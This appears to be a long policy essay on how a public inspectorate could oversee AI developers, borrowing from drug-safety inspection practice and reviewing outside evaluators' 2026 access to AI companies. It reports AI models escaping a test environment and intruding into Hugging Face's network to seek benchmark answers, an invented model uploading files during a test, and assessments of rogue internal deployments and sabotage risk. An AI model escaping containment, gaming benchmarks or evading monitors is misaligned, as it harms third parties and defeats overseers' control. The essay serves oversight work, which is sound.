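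For-cause visits also find more serious problems. Over the two years to March 2022, the MHRA's 35 for-cause inspections produced eight critical findings, compared with three from 34 routine ones. Part of the difference comes from how inspectors grade findings, since they can rate a failure as critical solely because the company promised to fix it and didn't.

But the routine visits were useful. In 2020–21 inspectors visited a company that the MHRA had never inspected before, without a tip-off or any particular suspicion. They found that it had received numerous complaints about the quality of a product, with a significant impact on patient safety, and had never treated them as a possible warning sign. If the inspectorate had waited for a trigger, it would have depended on the company to notice the problem, which the company was failing to do.

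### Does better targeting prevent more harm?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces but has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One of its programmes focused on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*.

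OSHA chose some of the workplaces in this programme at random, so researchers could compare workplaces that were inspected with similar ones that were not. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. The simpler rule of inspecting where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the three researchers put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured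 workers over a decade, worth nearly $1 billion. These figures are estimates, since OSHA did not try either rule.

The gain is so large because a bad record is a rather poor guide to present danger. A factory may have had an unlucky year, or may have since replaced the machine that was hurting people. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme and found that inspections helped most in manufacturing plants below the 90th percentile for injuries, rather than in those with the worst records.

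Records can also be false. A post from the Center for Progressive Reform points out that if OSHA chooses which firms to inspect by injury rate alone, it visits many that comply fully and misses those whose rates look low because they report inaccurately.

An AI inspectorate can't copy the method, because Johnson and his colleagues had data on tens of thousands of workplaces, and half a dozen developers are too few to train a useful prediction model. The lesson about old records still applies, probably more strongly to AI, because a developer may have replaced its models, its monitoring and half its staff since the last inspection.

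I would be more careful with the idea of going where a visit will prevent the most harm.

That rule prioritises visits to companies that respond well to inspectors. This is sensible for workplace injuries, but an inspectorate should be least willing to skip a stubborn AI developer with a dangerous model, even if the visit achieves nothing without the threat of a fine.

### Which process, which model, which moment

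There are so few developers that an inspectorate the size of the MHRA's could visit each one several times a year. It would still have to choose which processes to inspect at each company, for which models, and when in a model's development a visit would be most useful.

The timing of inspections matters much less for drugs than for AI. The European Medicines Agency's *Union procedure on the coordination of EU pharmacovigilance inspections* (2014) starts from a four-year cycle, which inspectors can shorten or lengthen according to risk. A medicine stays the same over those four years. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of what arms control inspections might offer an AI treaty, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. On a four-year cycle, inspectors could miss several generations of models.

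A shorter fixed interval, such as a visit every March, would be simple and fair, and no company could complain of being singled out. But companies would know when to tidy up, and March might fall in a quiet period between two important models. The alternative is to inspect when certain events occur.

| Event | What to check at that point | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run begins | Whether test environments are sealed off, what monitoring is running and who reads the alerts | The inspectorate relies on the developer to announce the run |
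| Staff start using a new model widely | The dated risk assessment, the access log and the safeguards | The developer can describe wide use as a test |
| An incident comes to light | The first log entry, who knew about it, and whether older logs hold similar cases | The harm has already happened |
| The safety framework changes | The reasons for the change and any test results that came just before it | Inspectors may hear of the change up to 30 days later |

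The model involved in OpenAI's Medicare incident was not on sale, so inspections limited to models on sale would not have covered it. A visit at the start of training could have examined the monitoring before anything went wrong. Some outside evaluators also argue that tests just before release come too late, as a later section explains.

A visit after the Hugging Face attack in July would have come too late to prevent the Medicare access, but might have revealed it sooner. Inspectors could have asked on their first day for the search of old activity that eventually uncovered the access.

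Visits tied to events should concentrate on safeguards and staff. An inspector can only see safeguards working while the model is running, and staff who have just handled an incident remember who decided what. Inspectors can leave comparing the dates in a company's records to routine visits, because it works just as well six months later, provided that the company has kept the records.

Too many triggers would also defeat their purpose. If every new model and training run prompted a visit, inspectors would always be on site, and the state might as well assign embedded evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes. A reasonable limit would be to visit when a model is the first at its company to reach a new risk level under the company's framework, or the first to work with much less human supervision than before.

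Someone also has to decide that a trigger has occurred, and officials may hesitate when the company is powerful. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors describe this problem in arms control, where countries tend not to demand a special inspection if a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose automatic triggers based on unusual patterns of computing, so that nobody has to make an accusation. A national inspectorate could use simpler automatic triggers. If the law required a visit within 30 days of any late incident report, a minister would find it harder to do a favour for a large developer.

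For most developers, a sensible plan would combine at least one routine visit a year, on a date the company can't predict, with visits triggered by the events in the table. The routine visit would cover whatever the triggered visits had left out.

### An example with 60 inspector-days

In this invented example, an inspectorate oversees two developers, Alder and Birch. After setting aside time for for-cause visits, it has 60 inspector-days left for the year. The MHRA counts inspector-days by multiplying the length of a visit in days by the number of inspectors, so two inspectors on site for three days use six.

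Alder is the larger company and has more users. Inspectors have checked all four of its processes and found problems in each. At Birch, nobody has ever checked how the company assesses risks or whether its safeguards work.

The inspectorate scores each process on four factors:

- **Hazard**, from 1 to 3, is how much harm a failure could do.
- **Exposure**, from 1 to 3, is how widely people use the developer's models.
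- **Past findings** is 0 for none, 1 for minor, 2 for major and 3 for critical.
- **Time** is the number of full years since the last check, up to 3, and a process that nobody has checked also gets 3.

The scores happen to add up to 60, so each point is worth one day. The last column shows the result if the inspectorate triples the weight of past findings.

| Process | Hazard | Exposure | Past findings | Time | Score and days | Days if findings count triple |
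|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Alder: risk assessment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Alder: safeguards | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Alder: staff concerns | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Birch: incident reporting | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Birch: risk assessment | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Birch: safeguards | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Birch: staff concerns | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
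| **Total** | | | | | **60** | **60** |

With equal weights, Alder gets 32 days and Birch 28. When findings count triple, the points total 80, so each point is worth three-quarters of a day. Alder's share rises to 36 days and Birch's falls to 24, although nothing has changed at either company.

Most of the days Birch loses come from the wrong processes. Its risk assessment and safeguards drop from eight days each to six because they have no past findings, but they have none because nobody has checked them. The FDA avoids this mistake by listing every uninspected factory regardless of score. PIC/S instead gives a medium score when information about a site's complexity or criticality is missing. If the inspectorate adapted that approach by giving Birch's two unchecked processes a 2 for past findings, each would score 14 points under the tripled weight, compared with 12 for the same processes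 at Alder.

Choosing the weight is a matter of judgment, because no formula gives the right one. An inspectorate that mainly wants old problems fixed will weight past findings heavily, while one more worried about unknown problems will give more weight to time. Its staff should at least try a few different weights before they settle the plan. If a process gets the same number of inspection days under all of them, the choice of weight hardly matters for that process.

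### Gaming the score, and visits by lot

Once a developer knows how the score works, it can try to lower the score without lowering the risk. It could describe wide internal use as testing to reduce its exposure, or move a risky activity to a contractor whose work the inspectorate doesn't score. If the time since the last inspection counts heavily, the developer can also estimate when the next one is due and prepare for it.

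Incidents are the most worrying case, because if each reported incident raises a company's score, a company that searches its logs and reports what it finds will get more inspections than one that never looks. A scoring rule should not penalize companies for the kind of search that uncovered the Medicare access. An inspectorate could instead raise the score when it first learns of an incident from a source other than the company, such as a journalist, a whistleblower or METR's catalogue. Module III already treats a mismatch between a company's reports and other sources as grounds for a visit.

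The FDA's manual names the factors in its model but not their weights, and this secrecy helps a little. With only a few developers, though, each could probably guess the weights after a few years of visits. Judgement is another defence, since an experienced inspector may notice that something is wrong at a company with a low score. (A later section describes an experiment in Gujarat that tested the value of this kind of discretion.) But judgement can also turn into favouritism, so the PIC/S requirement to write down the reasons is worth copying.

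The simplest protection is to choose some visits at random. The EU procedure lists "introduction of a random element" among the ways to refine the selection. In the example, the inspectorate could reserve six of its 60 days for a process drawn at random from the eight. Birch's channel for staff concerns, which has the lowest score under both sets of weights, would then be as likely to be drawn as any other process, so the company could not neglect it without risking discovery.

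Random visits also test the scoring, because inspectors who go only where they expect trouble never learn how much there is elsewhere. Johnson and his colleagues could measure the effect of OSHA's inspections only because OSHA had made some of its choices at random. With two developers and eight processes, a reliable statistic would take many years of random visits, so the main benefit for AI is deterrence. But a single serious finding in a process that scored near the bottom would be a good reason to review the scoring weights.

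## Carrying out the visit

Inspectors usually have less than a week at a company to find out how it handles safety. Almost everything they see comes from people who know the systems far better than the inspectors do and who want a clean report. Medicines inspectors therefore compare the company's documents with what its staff say, then check both against the original records.

### How a drug safety inspection runs

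Inspectors announce most visits by letter. EMA's *Union procedure on the preparation, conduct and reporting of EU veterinary pharmacovigilance* (2024), which covers animal medicines, treats six to eight weeks' notice as enough for a routine inspection and warns against giving more than necessary. The company needs some of that time to make sure the right people will be there. It can also use the time to tidy up, so inspectors should ask about any procedure it approved or backlog it cleared in the week after the letter arrived.

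Inspectors ask for documents before they visit. Under EMA's *Guidance for applicants/MAHs involved in GMP, GCP and GVP inspections* (2022), the company has ten working days to send its master file and a written statement that inspectors will have direct access to all documents and databases, including source documents. After reading the master file, the inspectors ask for more documents.

A good master file matches what inspectors find later. In the year to March 2018, the MHRA inspected a company whose file did not fully describe its safety system, which disrupted the planning and conduct of the inspection. Nineteen of the 22 inspections that year produced a finding about the information companies gave to regulators, and the master file was the most common problem. Much of this was probably carelessness, but a company could also hide a badly run contractor by leaving it out of the file.

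At the opening meeting, the lead inspector explains the scope and legal basis of the visit, and the company presents an overview of its system. The presentation is mainly useful as a list of claims to test. Inspectors should agree a time limit for it in advance, because a company with something to hide could use a long presentation to reduce the time left for inspection.

The inspectors then read documents and interview the staff who do the work. According to MHRA's *What to expect from GPvP inspections* (2018), they rarely fix exact times for interviews, because it is more productive to read first and ask questions as they come up. They may change the inspection's scope during the visit if they suspect a serious failure. The responsible person or a deputy must be available throughout, and inspectors may interview a senior executive if there is a serious problem.

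Interview answers are most useful when a record can confirm them, because companies can prepare staff to give smooth answers or send someone who speaks well instead of the person who does the job. pharmaphorum's *Life sciences inspections and investigations*, an advice article for companies, recommends having someone accompany the inspectors at all times. In for-cause inspections, company representatives can ask to attend witness interviews, although probably only as observers. Even a silent observer may make a junior employee more guarded.

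Inspectors also look at the safety database, either by searching it themselves or by asking for a demonstration. Demonstrations are easier to manipulate because the operator can pick an example that works. Naming a case and watching someone find it in the live system is safer. Sometimes nobody at the company can find the case. In the year to March 2017, the MHRA made a critical finding against a company that could not access its own safety records after changing contractors.

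Tracing individual cases is the most revealing part of the visit. Inspectors compare a sample of the company's reports with the original documents to check that staff recorded the right date and left nothing out. This can't reveal a case that never entered the database, so the checklist in EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Report*, a template for inspectors, also includes comparing the database with the company's quality complaints and medical enquiries. That comparison should find a pharmacist's call that appears only in the phone log.

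Tracing can also reveal that a company has misled its regulator. In 2017–18, the MHRA inspected a company that used an electronic system to control the risks of certain products. Failures in the system had made the company's reports to the MHRA about how well the controls worked inaccurate, and the company had not fully disclosed the failures it knew about. When FDA inspectors find that a report omits or misrepresents relevant information, they copy both the report and the source documents so that the company can't later dispute their contents.

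The visit ends with a closing meeting, where the inspectors present their findings and the company can correct misunderstandings. The MHRA sends its written report within 25 working days of the closing meeting or of receiving the last document, whichever is later. A company could therefore delay the report by sending one document late, so inspectors should set a cut-off date and list whatever has not arrived by then. Under the EU's veterinary procedure, inspectors record any refusal of access and can warn the EMA about an urgent critical finding before the report is ready.

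### How many records to check

Inspectors can't trace every case, so they need to know how many are enough. Suppose a share p of the records is faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one faulty record is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows how many records inspectors need to check for a 95% chance of catching at least one with a problem. The last column assumes that tracing a record takes 20 minutes, which is optimistic for a complicated case.

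| Share of records that are faulty | Records to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 10 hours |
| 5% | 59 | About 20 hours |
| 2% | 149 | About 50 hours |

If inspectors check 59 records and find them all sound, they have good evidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty, though some may still be.

The formula assumes that the inspectors choose records at random, so it doesn't apply if the company chooses them. It also assumes that the list is very long, so it underestimates the chance of finding a faulty record in a shorter list. If ten of 200 records are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

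The inspectors must also recognise a fault when they see it. If they notice only half of the faults, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5%, and their chance of finding at least one in 59 records falls from 95% to 78%. They would need to check 119 records to bring it back to 95%.

The most important assumption is that the list is complete, because inspectors can't find a case that isn't on it, however many they sample. Even with a complete list, random sampling is better at finding habitual sloppiness than a single disaster. If a company has hidden one terrible incident among 2,400 records, a sample of 59 has about a 2.5% chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore add cases they have reason to suspect, such as incidents reported in the press or alerts that somebody closed within seconds, and leave these out of the calculation.

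### Five days at an AI developer

The year's plan allots 32 inspector-days to Alder, the larger of the two invented developers in the previous section. In this example, three inspectors spend five days there, using 15 of the 32. The inspectors have powers like those of medicines inspectors, and they particularly want to know how the company released a model called Alder 4 in June.

Six weeks before the visit, the inspectors write to Alder to ask for a list of every model running in the company, including research models, and the monitoring on each. They also ask for all alerts and incident records from the past year, every version of the safety framework, and the file on the decision to release Alder 4. In the letter, they forbid Alder to delete any logs, but they don't say which records they will trace or whom they will interview.

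On Monday, after a half-hour overview from the company, the inspectors test whether the lists are complete. Alder's safety team wrote the list of models, so the inspectors compare it with records from the software that allocates computing power, which other people keep for other reasons. Those records show 46 models running in the past month, but the list has 41. Two of the missing five are copies under new names, and the other three are research models that nobody is monitoring.

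On Tuesday the inspectors trace a random sample of 59 of the 2,400 alerts that Alder's systems produced in the past year. One dates from early on a Saturday in May, when a model working on a coding test connected to an outside website. An engineer read the alert on Monday morning, marked it "expected test behaviour" and closed it two minutes later. The inspectors ask for the test plan, which allowed no outside connections, and the network log, which shows that the model uploaded files. Because the engineer had mislabelled the alert, nobody considered whether Alder had to report the incident or fixed the gap that had allowed the connection.

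By the evening they have found four mishandled alerts. If the rest of the list is similar, Alder mishandled about 160 over the year, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 400. The inspectors therefore ask Alder to recheck the other alerts to find out how large the problem is.

On Wednesday, the inspectors review Alder 4. The developer promised in its framework that staff would test whether the final version could carry out cyberattacks, and that a committee would read the results before approving the release. The test report describes a version from 28 May, but the developer released one from 11 June, after two more weeks of training. The inspectors can confirm that the versions are different by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change whenever a file does.

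Somebody at Alder may have had good reason to think the extra training made no difference. The inspectors ask for a dated, written record of that judgement, and check the edit history of the committee's minutes to make sure nobody wrote them after the inspection letter came. They also ask for every test run, including those missing from the report, because a company can run a test five times and report the mildest result.

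On Thursday morning the inspectors check whether the monitoring works. They pick ten of the monitored models at random and have an Alder engineer send each one a harmless request that should set off an alarm. Nine alerts reach the engineer on duty. The tenth goes to the mailbox of somebody who left the company in March, which nobody has been reading. Alder had said on a slide at the opening meeting that it monitors all internal use, and all ten requests did raise alerts, but one of those alerts reached nobody who could act on it.

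The inspectors spend the afternoon interviewing eight people they have chosen from duty rotas and access lists, including a contractor and the person who ran the cyberattack tests. They ask what happened on a particular night rather than whether staff follow the procedure. No managers or company lawyers are in the room, though employees may bring a colleague or their own lawyer. Eight interviews are more than the inspectors strictly need, but the extra ones make it harder for a manager to work out who said what.

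Drug safety practice doesn't guarantee private interviews, so an AI law should provide for them explicitly. They matter more at an AI developer because some of the most important judgments, such as how worrying a test result is, may leave little trace in the logs.

On Friday the inspectors request any missing documents, agree on their findings and hold the closing meeting. Alder can still show there that the inspectors have misread a log, a mistake that outsiders are quite likely to make when they spend a week with unfamiliar software. The three unmonitored models are too urgent to wait 25 working days for the written report, so the inspectors raise them on Monday and ask on Friday what Alder has done about them.

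### Should the company know they are coming?

Unannounced pharmacovigilance inspections are rare. EMA's Module III allows them when notice could defeat the purpose of the inspection or when a safety problem is urgent. The usual argument for giving notice is that key staff, such as the only person who understands the database, may otherwise be away.

The FDA's factory inspections offer some evidence on the effect of advance notice. Its inspectors usually arrive at American drug plants unannounced, while foreign plants have often had weeks to prepare. In May 2025, the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. It said it carries out about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, and finds serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign plants have had notice. This shows that the foreign plants had more problems, but it doesn't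 show how much the notice helped them hide problems.

An earlier pilot in India is more informative, because it changed the notice and stayed in one country. From January 2014 to July 2015, the FDA gave Indian plants little or no warning. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in the book *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. The FDA did not choose plants for the pilot at random, and it was already worried about Indian manufacturers after a series of scandals, so some of the rise may have come from inspectors looking harder. Still, it is hard to believe that the surprise made no difference. (A later section describes a study of polluters that behave better on monitored days.)

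At an AI developer, the effect of advance notice would depend on the type of evidence. Six weeks' notice would not affect a network log from May if the company can't edit or delete it. But the company could use that time to switch on monitoring for three forgotten research models, or to arrange for its best engineers to be on duty during the week of the visit.

A sensible compromise would be to announce the long visit but keep the samples and interviewees secret, and to add a one-day unannounced visit to check live systems. The inspectors would need working accounts on the company's systems beforehand, or they would spend most of the day waiting for access.

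### On site or by video?

The pandemic forced the MHRA to inspect from a distance. All of its inspections in the year to March 2021 were remote, according to *Pharmacovigilance Inspections Report*, a trade summary of the agency's figures. The MHRA tried several formats, including one in which inspectors only read documents and interviewed nobody.

Remote inspection saves travel and works tolerably well for reading documents. EMA's *Remote pharmacovigilance inspections of MAHs during a crisis situation* (2020) warns that inspectors will have little or no direct contact with staff and more difficulty getting documents on time. It tells them to confirm who is present in each session and to state in the report what they did not cover. If they can't examine a significant problem properly remotely, they should consider a site visit.

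Inspectors could review most of an AI developer's records remotely, since nearly all of them are electronic. But inspectors can't be sure that a video interview is private, because a manager could be sitting next to the camera. Remote access also creates a new route to some very sensitive files. For example, a log that shows how a model escaped its test environment would be useful to anyone who wanted to help another model do the same.

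*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, suggests that only part of the audit team see certain information, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Inspectors could do the same. At their own offices, they could read procedures and choose their samples. They could then travel to the company to open sensitive logs on its machines, test the alarms and talk to staff.

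### How sure can the inspectors be?

Two assessors can both report that a company's safeguards work, even if one read a document from the company and the other tested the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. They wrote the levels for audits, but the levels are also useful for inspections. Higher levels involve more access, which can include the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

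| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What an assessor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly what a particular system is like | The peak of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
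| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes; few assumptions taken on trust | Whether safety claims hold across the full range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deception by the company itself | That the company is not deceiving the assessor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Existing work by outside evaluators such as METR, covered in the next section, therefore reaches AAL-1 at best. The visit to Alder looks most like AAL-2, because the inspectors examined the whole company and checked its statements against logs. It could not reach AAL-4, because if Alder had rented computers under another company's name and trained a model on them, the scheduling software would not have listed that model, and the inspectors would have missed it despite five days of careful tracing.

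A law that makes it a crime to lie to an inspector gives staff a strong reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't increase what the inspector can verify. Inspectors should therefore state in their report the level of assurance and what they took on trust. The EMA's template already contains a similar warning, that the report should not be taken to mean that areas the inspectors did not examine are satisfactory.

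The conclusions can also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For Alder, the inspectors could write that the alarms worked on nine of ten models with the settings in use that Thursday. That finding would lapse if Alder replaced its monitoring software in the autumn.

### What internal audit can prepare

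A company can do much of this checking itself. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they check can't easily overrule them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers cover company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They argue that internal auditors could fill this gap because they can see more of the company, more often, than most outsiders.

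Before an inspection, internal auditors could check the list of models against the scheduling software every month, trace their own random samples of alerts and maintain an index of where each type of record is kept. The inspectors would then spend Monday on harder questions. They could also retrace ten of the auditors' cases and, if they reached the same conclusions, rely on the auditors' work for some routine checks.

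Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly different audit results go out of date. Results about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while results about governance last longest. This suggests that internal auditors should repeat the tests of alarms and filters throughout the year, while inspectors concentrate on who makes the decisions and whether anyone can stop a release.

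Internal audit can't replace the inspection, however. The board approves the audit plan, so the board can leave out a subject it would rather not know about, and an auditor who finds a serious failure may have no duty to tell anyone outside the company. In another of the MHRA's critical findings from 2017–18, the company already knew about several failures in its safety system and had not fixed them. An internal auditor could have reported those failures again but could not have made the company fix them.

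## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see inside AI companies

The visit to Alder is invented, and no public inspectorate has yet made a real one like it. The closest equivalent so far is the work of outside evaluators whom AI companies chose to let in during 2026. METR, the nonprofit that keeps the catalogue of agent incidents, did most of this work. By autumn, six of its staff were working in Anthropic's offices, although Anthropic could still remove confidential evidence from what they published.

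### Why tests before release come too late

Until recently, an outside evaluator usually received a nearly finished model shortly before the public did. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way in June, using the model's programming interface to run it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks weren't hard enough to show the limit of what the model could do, so METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it.

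METR had already criticised this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before sale suits cars and toys because their main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it in-house.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of new models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models broke out of the test environment and used a vulnerability to run code on Hugging Face's systems. They then collected login credentials and moved through the company's network, apparently looking for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face was dealing with the intrusion on 11 July, but the public did not learn that the models were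 OpenAI's until 21 July.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, based its case for access on this incident. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that no test of the final version could have caught the problem, because the attack happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use, and that models may detect when they are being tested. Shortly after the attack, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

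The argument about timing is convincing. The models were also running without safeguards that a released version would normally have, so testing the released version would have meant examining something quite different. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to be one of the evaluators that companies let in. An evaluator based at OpenAI would have helped only if they had looked at the right test environment before July. OpenAI's own staff, with all their access, took about two months to find the Medicare intrusion in their records.

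### A month with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had taken a broader approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of AI progress.

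METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

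METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which confidential facts METR could include in the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

However, any company could also leave the pilot silently any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew when it disliked the results.

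METR also acknowledged subtler pressures. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an inspectorate would want.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

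METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. The same month, METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

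The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

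METR also drew on confidential material from earlier work for this review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The miscounted survey answer is the kind of error that medicines inspectors find when they compare a company's report with the original documents. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version but could not require it to.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers, three METR researchers, worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after reading Anthropic's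 comments but did not change their conclusions.

Because the review was published, readers know that Anthropic didn't veto it. If it had, the public might never have known about the review. Reviews published under such terms could therefore look more favourable overall than the full set, including any that were vetoed, even if everything published is accurate.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

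On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. He worried most about AI's growing ability to build its own successors. The essay also called for embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, in the leading companies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

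Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), setting out what such promises should mean. The letter links to posts in which the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, including candid one-on-one conversations. They would allow only temporary redactions that protect listed interests, such as security and intellectual property. They also asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions.

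President Trump and six companies signed a looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the end of the month. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting and that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. For now it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

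The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors *or* evaluators. On a literal reading, a company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor to check its paperwork, without letting any outsider test an unreleased model.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic went further than the accord required. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

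Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR was already conducting a large assessment of Anthropic when the company made the announcement. The assessors wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of the change was due to AI. The work ran inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing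 power, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers in the comparison.

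### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers."

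The reason for the redactions is plausible. An account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its rivals, and anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down should hesitate to publish it. But the same reason applies to nearly all the good evidence on this question, and outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary.

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Chan and Huamani report that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that its own staff partly disagreed. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers can't judge the evidence for themselves.

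The assessment still revealed information that Anthropic had not published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

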